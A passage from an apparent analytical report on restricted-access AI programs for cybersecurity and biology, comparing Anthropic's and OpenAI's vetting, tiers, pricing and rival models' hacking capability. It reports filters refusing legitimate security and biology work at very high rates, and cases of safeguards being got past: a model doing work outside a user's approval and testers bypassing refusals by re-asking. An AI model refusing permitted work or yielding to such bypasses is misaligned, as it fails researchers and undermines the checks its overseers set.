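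Applicants who fail can try again after seven days. Those who qualify for a lower tier get it while Anthropic considers the rest of the application.

### A small testing firm without certifications

Suppose a firm of four people tests the security of local hospitals' networks. It has been in business for three years, but neither the firm nor its testers hold any certifications. It could probably get Defense Access within days, which would let it analyze malware and confirm flaws in its own systems. But it earns its income by breaking into clients' networks with their permission, which requires Red Team Access.

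A testing firm can qualify for that tier with one strong proof in its own name, such as an accreditation or full membership in an international forum of incident response teams. Without one, it needs all four of these weaker proofs: a business registration at least a year old; public information about its services; a recent contract, test report or client reference with the private details removed; and at least two testers with certifications in offensive security. The invented firm has the first three but not the two certified testers.

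The firm could send two people to take the exams, or it could seek a recent CVE credit, which Anthropic also accepts as strong proof. A CVE credit is public recognition for finding a flaw listed in the standard catalog of software vulnerabilities. Defense Access covers independent bug bounty research, so the firm could use that access to look for such a flaw. Meeting the criteria still doesn't guarantee approval.

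The four testers would also have to use company-controlled devices, restrict outgoing network traffic and pass background checks. Once they have Red Team Access, they need a separate approval, which takes about a week, to use it for clients. If Anthropic meets its targets and the two reviews run one after the other, the firm waits about three weeks before it can use the model on a hospital's network.

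A large company's red team can qualify its people more easily, because it can submit published research or a redacted report instead of certifications. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy worried that managed access would favor well-funded organizations, and these rules do to some extent. They are still more open than Glasswing, which a four-person firm had no way to apply for.

### After approval

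An outsider could bypass the vetting by stealing an approved customer's login, so Anthropic requires phishing-resistant login, such as with a physical security key, for the two higher tiers. The rule extends to Defense Access on December 15, 2026. This kind of login works only on the genuine website, so a fake login page captures nothing useful.

Software usually logs in with an API key, a long password that a program sends with each request. Programmers sometimes leave keys in shared code, where anyone who finds one can use it until somebody cancels it. Defense customers must replace their keys at least every seven days until December 15, and after that they can't use keys at all. Anthropic recommends replacing keys with workload identity federation, in which a program proves its identity through the service it runs on and gets a credential that soon expires. On Anthropic's developer console,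 customers in the two higher tiers must already have keys turned off.

Anthropic enforces some of these rules through its own software. The console counts users in the two higher tiers, and if a customer exceeds its cap, all of its teams lose access until the number comes down. Anthropic relies on the customer's word for background checks and control of devices. The caps limit how many insiders could misuse the model, but they limit spending less, because one tester can run several AI agents all day.

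To catch misuse by customers it has approved, Anthropic keeps their data and has people review requests that its automatic monitors flag. Organizations that already have an exemption from data retention for Fable or Mythos may use the program internally without having their data kept. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes Anthropic's planned Enterprise Frontier Safeguards as zero data retention combined with automated monitoring. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that resells Claude, doesn't yet support the human reviews, so most of its customers cannot join the program.

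Anthropic forbids some acts in every tier, including extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working), mass destruction of data and physical damage. The program loosens only the cybersecurity filters. In Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email that one customer posted online, the company approved the looser filters for the uses the customer had described. It can narrow or withdraw access whenever it sees a violation.

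A ban works only if filters or monitors enforce it. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes joining the program in April as a professional red teamer and finding that Opus 4.7 would still do work that his approval expressly excluded. He also judged that the vetting "wasn't exactly robust". His test predates the three tiers and the newer models, so it doesn't show how well the current bans hold, but it does show that the old program relied more on admitting honest customers than on blocking misuse.

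### The rule on resale

Approval covers a customer's work on its own systems. Anthropic treats work for clients as external use, and each service or product needs its own approval. It sorts them by how close the client gets to the model:

| Offering | What the client gets | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Managed service | Finished work, such as a report, that the firm's staff have reviewed | Open to applications |
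| Constrained product | A defensive tool the client can use without directing the model or seeing its raw output | Open, for Defense Access with data retention |
| Unconstrained product | Any other product, such as one that lets the client prompt the model | Not available |

When the three tiers began, only managed services were open. Within two months, Anthropic had also opened constrained products, the safer kind of product.

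Without the rule, a security company with Red Team Access could sell a chat tool to, say, 1,000 clients. Anthropic would have vetted one organization and capped it at 75 users, yet people at 1,000 others could ask for exploits. Each of them would be as hard to judge as a member of the public, and Anthropic would be relying on a vendor with a financial interest in accepting them all.

But selling through security companies would also be an easy way to reach customers who lack the staff to use a restricted model themselves. Approved firms can currently reach those customers only indirectly. Escape, which sells automated security testing, uses its access for research that feeds into its platform. According to Cymulate's *Frequently Asked Questions*, its customers see the benefits in its product without interacting directly with Anthropic's model. Firms can also sell managed services, but their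 staff must run and review every job, so sales can grow only as fast as the firms hire.

In the illustrative formula, Anthropic would recover another 0.4 out of a total potential income of 100 if products that clients could prompt raised $v$, the share of restricted demand that it can serve, from 70% to 80%. The remaining cost of restraint would fall from 4.4 to 4.0. One serious attack through a careless reseller could easily cost more than that gain, at least until Anthropic has a way to check the reseller's clients.

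Users of outside coding tools that run on Claude can already apply to the program through the tools' makers, and Anthropic verifies the users itself. Extending this to security products would bring in more income without leaving the vetting to resellers, but every client would have to complete the paperwork.

### What applicants report

Several people discovered the program when a filter interrupted them. Helton had asked about settings in Git, a common tool for tracking changes to code, and Anthropic approved him a few days after he applied. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, reports that a filter blocked a request for help analyzing a worm that attacked Claude Code. Anthropic approved the writer that afternoon, apparently because the writer had published work under a real name.

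van de Meer (2026), in *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, gives the fullest account of an application, from late September. The filter had stopped him in a session where he intended nothing offensive. He points out that it examines everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a user can trigger it without typing anything suspicious. He showed his ID, filled in a form, and offered his blog and public profiles as evidence. Joining cost nothing, and he approved of the restriction.

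These accounts probably make the program look easier to get into than it is, because people who write publicly about security have public evidence to show. yurukusa (2026), an independent user guide from June, claims that the program often rejected individual developers automatically. The guide gives little support for this, but Anthropic wrote in July that it expected to turn down some eligible applicants by mistake.

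Anthropic warns approved customers in all three tiers that its filters may still block work their tier allows. Sometimes the cause is administrative. On most business accounts, the new access doesn't take effect until an administrator assigns it to particular teams, and a user who logs in through the wrong account gets the public limits. A firm that has paid for certifications and waited weeks for a review will have less patience with a false positive than an ordinary subscriber will.

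Anthropic blames the delays in Red Team reviews on high demand. That demand is good for its revenue, since it means many firms want the product enough to assemble the paperwork. But a firm that must deliver a test next week can't wait for a review, and it could apply to OpenAI's rival program instead. Escape joined both programs in the same month.

### What the conditions cost Anthropic

| Condition | Term in the formula | Effect |
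|---|---|---|
| No individuals above Defense Access; caution about suppliers to armies, spies and police; no promptable products | $v$, share of demand that can pass vetting | Lowers it |
| Evidence, security controls, data retention, waiting | $f$, share of eligible buyers put off | Raises it |
| Free membership | $p$, price premium | Keeps it at zero |
| Reviewing applications and flagged requests | $C$, cost of checks | Raises it |
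| Program open only to people with security work to describe | $b$, loss of ordinary revenue | Leaves most of it in place |

Reviewing applications is probably the cheapest part of the program. If 200,000 organizations applied and each application took half an hour, the reviews would take 100,000 hours, or a year's work for about 50 people. At $200,000 each, those reviewers would cost $10 million, less than a thousandth of Anthropic's revenue from July to September. Red Team reviews take longer, and monitoring costs grow with use, but even ten times that sum would be small. The queue therefore probably exists because too few people can judge such applications, not because Anthropic is unwilling to pay them.

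The last row of the table matters more. A programmer whose ordinary work triggers the filter may have no security record to submit for verification, so only a more precise filter would help.

Anthropic has published no figures for applicants, approvals or refusals. *Secure.com Joins Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program*, from an approved vendor, introduces the nearest substitute, a map of companies that have announced their membership. Such a map leaves out in-house teams with no reason to advertise and firms that Anthropic refused. Outsiders therefore can't tell what share of the Red Team queue Anthropic will approve.

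## OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, and how soon rivals matched the restricted models

A security firm that can't wait for Anthropic's reviewers can apply to OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which opened on February 5, 2026, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The program is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's set of security products. A second seller matters because customers pay extra, or put up with paperwork, only for something they can't easily get elsewhere.

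### From a photo ID to a separate model

OpenAI launched the program with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model trained to refuse clearly malicious requests such as stealing passwords. OpenAI also used automatic monitoring to detect suspicious activity. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) warned that these measures might interfere with honest security work, and the program offered a way around them. Individuals could verify their identity through an automated check, and OpenAI worked with a limited set of organizations on more permissive models.

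On April 14, a week after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI added more tiers to Trusted Access for Cyber and a new model for the highest ones. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes GPT-5.4-Cyber as a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses less security work. It can also examine compiled software, such as suspected malware, without the source code. According to Willison's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the basic check was a photo of a government ID, processed by a company called Persona. Willison, an independent developer, found OpenAI's announcement "difficult to follow".

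OpenAI released the next model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, on May 7. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) uses a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites, to show what each level of access allowed. The public GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit for the flaw. The version for verified users wrote one but refused to run it against a live server. GPT-5.5-Cyber ran the exploit and broke into OpenAI's test machine. OpenAI had trained this model mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to be much more skilled than GPT-5.5. In June, OpenAI released an update that it said was also more capable. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) noted that Anthropic was "in limbo" with the US government at the time.

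In August OpenAI sorted customers into two tiers, Daybreak Blue for most defenders and Daybreak Red for teams that write exploits or attack systems with permission. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each version completed a set of sensitive requests, such as getting around a login:

| Version | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public | 1.5% |
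| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber (Daybreak Red) | 95.0% |

Blue removes the filters outside the model, but GPT-5.6 Sol has also learned to refuse such requests, so OpenAI has to train a separate model to fulfill them. Anthropic only removes filters from a model it already sells.

In August OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra after safety tests showed that the model had reached critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). It released Astra to the public on September 3 but held back some of the model's security skills. On November 5 it gave a select group of Red customers GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra tuned for security work. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 flaws in Linux and wrote working exploits for 948 of them, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol with the same tools,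 according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026).

The rules on OpenAI's help page in late November depend on both the customer's tier and the model:

| | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Not needed | Individuals, organizations, governments | Business and enterprise organizations |
| Typical work | Reviewing and patching one's own code | Malware analysis, incident response | Authorized attacks, research on new flaws |
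| GPT-6 Sol | Standard limits | Looser limits | Looser limits |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Standard limits | Standard limits | Looser limits |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Looser limits |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Only with separate approval |

So the tier with the easier checks loosens the limits only on older or smaller models. A Blue customer who moves to GPT-6.2 Astra gets the same limits as the public.

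### Verifying thousands or choosing fifty

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organizations whose software it considered critical. In the same month, OpenAI said it would extend Trusted Access for Cyber to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It wanted to grant access using "clear, objective criteria", such as proof of identity, and to automate more of the checks over time. OpenAI didn't think it was practical or appropriate for one company to decide who gets to defend themselves. Fouad Matin, an OpenAI security researcher, said in Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity.

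OpenAI also had a strategic reason. In February it predicted that many models with strong cyber skills, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available. If so, holding back a model keeps those skills from attackers only briefly and delays defenders in the meantime. Anthropic expected the same spread, but it wanted to use the remaining months to repair the most widely used software first, and it thought existing safeguards were too weak for a wider release.

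Both positions have weaknesses. Anthropic estimated that its list left out nearly everyone who needed the tool. OpenAI's identity check reveals little about what a customer intends. Its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, says the checks are not expected to stop all misuse and that they work alongside the company's other safeguards.

OpenAI's program was also less open than its enrollment suggested. Security researchers complained of persistent refusals from GPT-5.5-Cyber, and Axios reported in August that defenders faced high refusal rates from all the leading models. The 2.0% figure for Blue comes from a test of attack techniques and doesn't measure help with malware or log files, but a verified individual who wanted to write exploits gained almost nothing. Broadly, OpenAI gave many people slightly more than the public got, while Anthropic gave a few organizations nearly full access.

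The two companies often chose the same kind of top customer. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) names Cisco, CrowdStrike, Nvidia and JPMorgan Chase among the first members, and all four had helped launch Glasswing nine days earlier.

The programs have since grown more alike. Anthropic moved from a list to applications in October, and OpenAI added judgment to its objective criteria as its models became more dangerous. Individuals can no longer apply for Red, although a few have access as exceptions. Reviewers consider, among other things, an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security community. Neither a contract nor a purchase guarantees approval.

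Both companies also want to see what approved customers do. In April OpenAI warned that its more permissive models might come with limits on *zero data retention*, a contract term under which the AI company keeps no copy of a customer's prompts or answers. It was especially wary of customers who reach its models through another company's platform, because OpenAI may not know who they are or why they are asking. Daybreak approval still doesn't include zero retention. A customer that has zero retention and wants GPT-6 Cyber must set up a feature called Private Safety Processing and use the model only from approved internet addresses.

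### Prices, credits and enrollment

Anthropic charges the same for Mythos as for Fable, but OpenAI's September price list shows a large premium for its restricted model. The last column uses the same hypothetical job as before, in which a model reads 10 million tokens and writes 1 million.

| Model | Who could buy it | Price per million tokens, in / out | Cost of the sample job |
|---|---|---|---|
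| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public and Daybreak Blue | $4 / $20 | $60 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Public | $10 / $50 | $150 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Organizations Anthropic approved | $10 / $50 | $150 |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Daybreak Red | $12.50 / $75 | $200 |

OpenAI described the price of GPT-5.6 Sol as promotional, which exaggerates the price gap. Even so, GPT-5.6-Cyber cost over three times as much as the model OpenAI built it from, and OpenAI notes that it tends to use more tokens. In OpenAI's own tests, it was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into exploits. It was worse at finding flaws and writing them up, and on a harder exploit test within the standard limit of 300 steps. The most consistent difference was that it refused less often, so Red customers were paying largely for fewer refusals.

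The premium $p$ on this model is about 2.3, or 230%, while the illustrative company needed only 79% to recover everything it lost on restricted uses. By the same arithmetic, OpenAI would earn more from restricting exploit work than from allowing it, though this overstates the gain because buyers use less when the price triples. If approved buyers cut their use by half, the illustrative company would still recover about 4.7 of the 5 it had lost, before the cost of checks. OpenAI therefore has a commercial reason to restrict exploit work. Anthropic, with its equal prices, does not. The small customer base may also justify a higher price, since OpenAI has to spread the cost of training a separate model over few buyers.

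But OpenAI also gives usage away. It offered $10 million in credits in February. On September 3, in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), it committed $1 billion over six months to water utilities, local governments, community banks and others with little money for security. That is ten times what Anthropic had promised Glasswing partners. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* notes that the commitment consists of credits, access and training, not cash. The commitment probably costs OpenAI well under $1 billion, because OpenAI pays for the computing and not the list price. Most of these customers could not have paid that price, so OpenAI gives up little income and may win customers who pay later.

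By September, thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces were using Daybreak. That is about ten times as many organizations as Glasswing had in June, but the comparison overstates OpenAI's lead because its total includes both Blue and Red customers, and most of the capability that Mythos offered its partners is in Red. The published totals also leave out rejected applicants and how much of the billion dollars customers have used, so nobody outside OpenAI can work out what the restricted tier earns.

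OpenAI also reaches more customers through other companies. Approved customers may not resell their access or build it into products for clients. Security vendors who want to do that must join a separate partner program, in which OpenAI's engineers help them build the product and its safeguards. Partners had announced more than 35 such products and services by September. Amazon's cloud service has also offered GPT-5.6-Cyber to eligible customers since August 12, according to AWS's *Daybreak Red*. Selling through other companies raises $v$, the share of restricted demand that a company can serve, but makes OpenAI depend on its partners to notice a bad client.

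The program has produced repairs as well as sales. OpenAI's *Daybreak* reports that its work with the security firm Trail of Bits on 65 open-source projects found 1,885 possible flaws and produced 661 patches, of which maintainers accepted 458. By VulnCheck's count, maintainers had fixed a much smaller share of the flaws that Anthropic disclosed. The two sets of figures cover different projects and count different things, but they fit Anthropic's conclusion that people are the bottleneck, since volunteers can accept a tested patch faster than they can write one.

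### How long Mythos Preview stayed ahead

The laboratories' own scores are a poor guide to when a rival caught up. Companies report results on CyScenarioBench, the set of multi-stage attacks that Anthropic used to test its tiers, but each laboratory's scores come from different tasks, so Anthropic's score for Mythos 5.2 isn't comparable with another company's. OpenAI also ran its own versions of the exploit tests ExploitGym and ExploitBench.

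The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives different companies' models the same tests. One test, "The Last Ones", requires an attacker to complete 32 steps to take over a simulated company network. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the test.

| Date in 2026 | Model and maker | Who could use it | Result in outside tests |
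|---|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic | About 50 chosen organizations | Finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version in 6 of 10 |
| About April 23 | GPT-5.5, OpenAI | The public, with filters | 2 of 10, and 3 of 10 in a later test |
| June | GLM-5.2, Z.ai | Anyone (open-weight) | Got as far as a Claude model from November 2025 |
| July 16 | Kimi K3, Moonshot AI | Anyone (open-weight soon after launch) | 1 of 10 |
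| September 3 | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI | The public, with filters | Solved a harder AISI network in every completed run |

OpenAI matched Mythos Preview in little more than two weeks with GPT-5.5, an ordinary product. GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 52.4% for GPT-5.4, according to gentic.news. GPT-5.4-Cyber, which reporters treated as OpenAI's answer to Mythos, was released nine days before GPT-5.5 and was based on the clearly weaker GPT-5.4.

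*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* suggests that Anthropic then pulled ahead again. The newer version also finished a simulated attack on industrial equipment that no model had completed before. But ten attempts are too few to measure the gap on The Last Ones. If two models were equally good, a difference as large as six successes against three would occur by chance more than a third of the time.

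These tests measure what a model can do, but subscribers get only what the filters allow. OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 to the public with exploit-writing blocked for unverified users, much as Fable was sold seven weeks later. That is in tension with Anthropic's statement in May that no company had strong enough safeguards for such models. OpenAI evidently judged its own safeguards good enough, and it began earning money from unverified users' ordinary work while Anthropic's equivalent model was not on sale.

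Open-weight models took longer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag was six to ten months. AISI cautioned that this comparison is weak evidence of whether open models will repeat April's unusually large jump. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, for the research group Epoch AI, found a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, a later model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

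Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones about three months after Mythos Preview. TechInformed notes that the network was deliberately vulnerable and that the testers gave the model its first foothold. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model wrote exploits better than GLM-5.2 but failed at the hardest levels. One success in ten on a weakly defended network is far short of finding and exploiting unknown flaws in real software, the ability that led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview.

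On June 2 Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have models of the Mythos class within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. OpenAI had arguably reached that level before Anthropic made the forecast. The forecast looks more reasonable for open-weight developers. A lag of six or seven months behind April 7 would put an open model at the level of Mythos Preview in October or November, shortly before the forecast period begins, and the gap in exploit-writing suggests a somewhat later date. These results don't show when Google reaches that level, because AISI's latest comparison covers only OpenAI's models. The institute expects to test other laboratories' models later.

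By then the best restricted models had improved. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted entry point. With their safeguards off, both Astra models solved it in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, judged that the model could threaten real systems but reported no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

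The closest competitor matches any particular level of skill within weeks, and models that anyone can download match it after roughly half a year or more. Customers are in effect paying for a lead over everyone else, so once rivals catch up, a company can keep selling restricted access only by replacing the model, as OpenAI did in May, August and November.

### How a rival changes the remaining cost of restraint

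A competitor that also limits access to approved customers mainly affects the premium. JPMorgan Chase can compare OpenAI's price with Anthropic's, so neither company can charge it much more than the other for similar work. When GPT-5.6-Cyber launched in August, few customers had that choice, because Mythos was still largely confined to Glasswing partners. Since October, any security firm has been able to apply for Mythos, which costs less, so OpenAI's premium should be harder to maintain. Prices might hold if customers prefer to stay with the company that has already approved them, since a second application takes time and approved teams build their working methods around one company's tools.

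Each company's checks are more effective when its rivals also restrict access, because an attacker turned away by Anthropic can't simply buy the same capability from OpenAI. But attackers will try whichever program has the weaker checks, so strict vetting at one company improves safety less if its competitor is lax.

A rival model with no access restrictions does more damage, because it serves the people whom vetting turned away. The four-person testing firm without certifications can run GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 immediately, without applying. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive security tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI set it. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's testers, who got past the refusals by asking again. A firm that hosts the model itself also sends no data to anyone and pays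 less. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid an average of $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2.

The table puts invented but plausible changes into the illustrative formula from the first section, where a company's potential income was 100.

| Situation | What changes | Remaining cost of restraint |
|---|---|---|
| No close rival | Nothing | 4.40 |
| Rival with a similar gate | The approved tier sells at a 20% discount | 4.96 |
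| Rival with no gate | 40% of eligible buyers avoid the process instead of 20%, and the company loses 3% of ordinary revenue instead of 2% | 6.05 |
| Rival with no gate that also takes part of the market for restricted uses | As above, but unrestricted sales of those uses would bring in only 3 instead of 5 | 4.89 |

In the third case, the ordinary revenue matters most. Customers who were refused restricted work used to stay for everything else the model did, but once a rival will do both kinds of work, they may move their whole account. The last case gives a company more reason to keep its limits, because if it drops them late, it has to compete with a free model for the customers it hoped to win back, and those customers may no longer be worth much.

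The formula also leaves out model quality. Open models trail by months, and a bank defending its own network will want the strongest model it can get, so the approved customers who pay the most have the least reason to leave. Small firms and individuals are more likely to switch to open models. Each spends less, but there are far more of them.

An open rival also reduces the harm that the restriction prevents. In the earlier example, the company expected open release to cost it 5 in harm, liability and regulation. If attackers can already download a model that does half of what they wanted, the harm part of that 5 may shrink by half. Liability may not shrink at all, since a victim can sue the company whose model did the damage even if another model could have done it. A company that restricts mainly out of fear of lawsuits will therefore keep the restriction longer than one that restricts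 only to prevent attacks.

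## Biology models for approved laboratories

OpenAI announced GPT-Rosalind, a restricted model for drug discovery and other biological research, on April 16, 2026, two days after releasing GPT-5.4-Cyber, its restricted model for security. Anthropic did not enroll the first scientists in a comparable program until late August. The delay mattered more to its customers than it would have to OpenAI's, because Anthropic's public model refused almost all biology requests.

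### GPT-Rosalind

A new drug takes roughly 10 to 15 years to get from the choice of a target, usually a protein the drug should act on, to US approval. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) presents the model as a tool for the earliest part of that work. The model reads papers and databases, interprets DNA and protein sequences, and plans experiments. Its first customers included the drug makers Amgen and Moderna, the biological research organization Allen Institute, and the laboratory supplier Thermo Fisher Scientific.

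At first OpenAI accepted only qualified businesses and institutions in the United States. They paid nothing during this "research preview", and CFOtech UK reported that their use would not draw on existing credits.

On OpenAI's own tests, the model was only a little better than the one anybody could buy. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* compares the June version with GPT-5.5, the general model whose abilities it builds on:

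| Test | GPT-Rosalind | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicinal chemistry | 27.5% | 25.1% |
| Genomics and quantitative biology | 21.6% | 20.4% |
| Help with laboratory protocols | 63.2% | 55.8% |

GPT-Rosalind also used between 5% and 31% fewer tokens, so it would be cheaper to use at the same price per token. A laboratory that OpenAI turned away therefore lost little on this kind of work. The tests don't measure how often the public model refuses a biologist's request, which could matter more to a customer working on viruses.

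The terms have changed since April. OpenAI opened GPT-Rosalind to organizations worldwide on June 5, according to *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (Tarre, 2026). It also began running a workspace for approved organizations without an Enterprise account. It ended the preview on September 11 and started charging on October 5.

OpenAI now offers two levels of access, according to its *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. Rosalind Discovery covers everyday work such as reviewing papers, analyzing data and planning experiments. Rosalind Research is for "frontier biological work" and requires a further review. OpenAI monitors Discovery customers more strictly, which partly makes up for their lighter vetting. A limited set of Research customers can also use the newer GPT-6 Rosalind Research.

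The prices in the table come from OpenAI's price lists, except the price for ordinary GPT-5.5, which comes from Toolradar's *OpenAI API Pricing 2026* (2026). As before, the model reads 10 million tokens and writes 1 million in the sample job.

| Model | Who can buy it | Price per million tokens, in / out | Cost of the sample job |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Public | $5 / $30 | $80 |
| GPT-5.5 Rosalind, Discovery or Research | Approved organizations | $5 / $25 | $75 |
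| GPT-6 Astra | Public | $10 / $50 | $150 |
| GPT-6 Rosalind Research | Some Research customers | $15 / $75 | $225 |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Some Daybreak Red customers | $20 / $100 | $300 |

OpenAI charges Discovery and Research customers the same for the 5.5 models, so the looser limits cost nothing extra. But it prices the newer model 50% above GPT-6 Astra, its public flagship, which is a smaller premium than the one on GPT-6 Cyber.

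### The Life Sciences Verification Program

Anthropic developed its program with the US government. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that approved scientists get Claude Mythos with safeguards suited to professional research, and that the model's other safeguards all stay on. The program also loosens the biology limits on Opus and Sonnet models.

It makes two kinds of grant. A standard grant covers a whole team, which must renew it every year. A high-risk grant lifts the life-science blocks for a single project, and the team must renew it every six months. Anthropic's cybersecurity tiers depend on the type of work and on who is applying, and approval isn't tied to one project. Tying the riskiest permission to a project lets reviewers compare later requests with a stated purpose. It also makes more work for everybody, since a three-year vaccine project would need five renewals.

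In 2025, before the new program began, Anthropic let some trusted users work with models whose output its classifiers did not restrict. The program was still invite-only in early September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026). By the release of Mythos 5.2 in November, Anthropic was telling life scientists they could apply.

Data retention could put off a drug company, because an unpublished molecule may be the most valuable secret a small biotech firm has. Anthropic keeps Mythos traffic for 30 days by default, and its temporary exception for customers who already have zero data retention names only members of the cybersecurity program. OpenAI's approval doesn't include zero retention either.

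### Checking a laboratory

Laboratories come with more paperwork than penetration testers, whom an AI company has to vet using certificates, contracts and public reputation. In the United States, the National Institutes of Health requires institutions it funds for genetic engineering research to have a biosafety committee that reviews such experiments. Anyone who holds certain dangerous pathogens or toxins, such as the Ebola virus, must register with the federal government, and the FBI screens the people who will have access to them. An AI company could ask an applicant for the committee's approval or the registration, and so rely on a judgment that somebody better qualified has already made.

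A private firm that takes no federal money may have no biosafety committee. Biosafety rules apply to experiments and physical materials, so a team that designs proteins entirely on computers can fall outside them, even though such teams are the most likely to want an AI model.

OpenAI's published criteria are broader. *Request access* lists a legitimate research purpose with clear public benefit, a process for reporting misconduct, controls against insider misuse, and a named person accountable for safety. The person who submits the form also goes through a government ID check. These criteria test whether an organization is well run, but a well-run organization could still be doing dangerous work.

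The buyers are also fewer and larger. Almost every organization with a computer network has some use for security work, whereas a modest number of pharmaceutical companies do a large share of the world's drug research, so a reviewer can spend days on each. But each approved company may have thousands of scientists, and OpenAI relies on the customer's administrators to decide which of them can use the model. In its enterprise workspaces, an employee with two roles keeps access if either role allows it, so one careless setting can let in someone who should not have access.

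The biggest difference is how much harm a leak could do. When Anthropic retrained its filter in August, it wrote that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user abilities unavailable elsewhere. It also cited a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological or chemical weapons programs. A state program would have real laboratories, safety officers and plausible paperwork, so the checks that stop an amateur would be much less effective against it. This may be partly why Anthropic built its access program with the government and began with American organizations.

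A software company can fix a flaw within days and send the repair to every user, while vaccines take far longer and people have to agree to take them. However, an attacker with a stolen login would still need materials, equipment and laboratory skill, so most leaks of a biology model would probably harm nobody. The company selling the model has to weigh steady income against a rare but enormous loss.

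Suppose restricted biology models brought in $1 billion a year, and each year there was a one-in-a-thousand chance that a leak would cause a pandemic costing $10 trillion. The expected loss would be $10 billion a year, ten times the income. No AI company could pay $10 trillion in damages, so a company that considers only the part it might have to pay will be less careful than it should be.

Selling to approved customers also does less for defense in biology than in cybersecurity. A bank uses Mythos to close the same security holes that a criminal would use, but a company working on a cancer drug doesn't make anyone safer from a biological weapon. OpenAI has a separate program for customers who might, the *Rosalind Biodefense Program*, which offers the model free for work on disease surveillance, epidemic modeling and medical countermeasures. *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal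 agencies early access* (Buntz, 2026) reports that vetted outside developers can build tools with the model.

### What the filters cost ordinary researchers

The broad filter on Fable 5 hindered scientists from the start. Vals AI, a testing company, measured a refusal rate of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. Another tester, Artificial Analysis, found that the older Opus 4.8 took over on about 8% of the tasks in ten tests of economically useful work, mostly on science questions. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a swift backlash, made worse because Anthropic had promoted the model for drug discovery.

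Anthropic narrowed the filter on August 7. It rewrote the rules used to train the classifier, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, and retrained the classifier. Users could then ask Fable to interpret lab results, explain symptoms or teach them biology, and doctors and nurses could get more help with clinical work.

Laboratories gained much less from this than the 85% fall in downgrades suggests. In August, Anthropic said that all biology-related downgrades in its tests had fallen by that much. In September, it said the figure applied to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If most requests come from patients and students, the total can fall steeply without any change for a virologist. Anthropic itself wrote that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research and drug development.

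Anthropic and vaccine developers also count the filter's mistakes differently. When the filter blocks a developer's question about a viral protein, Anthropic counts the block as correct because the question is dual-use, while the developer counts it as a refusal of legitimate work. Retraining the filter won't resolve this disagreement.

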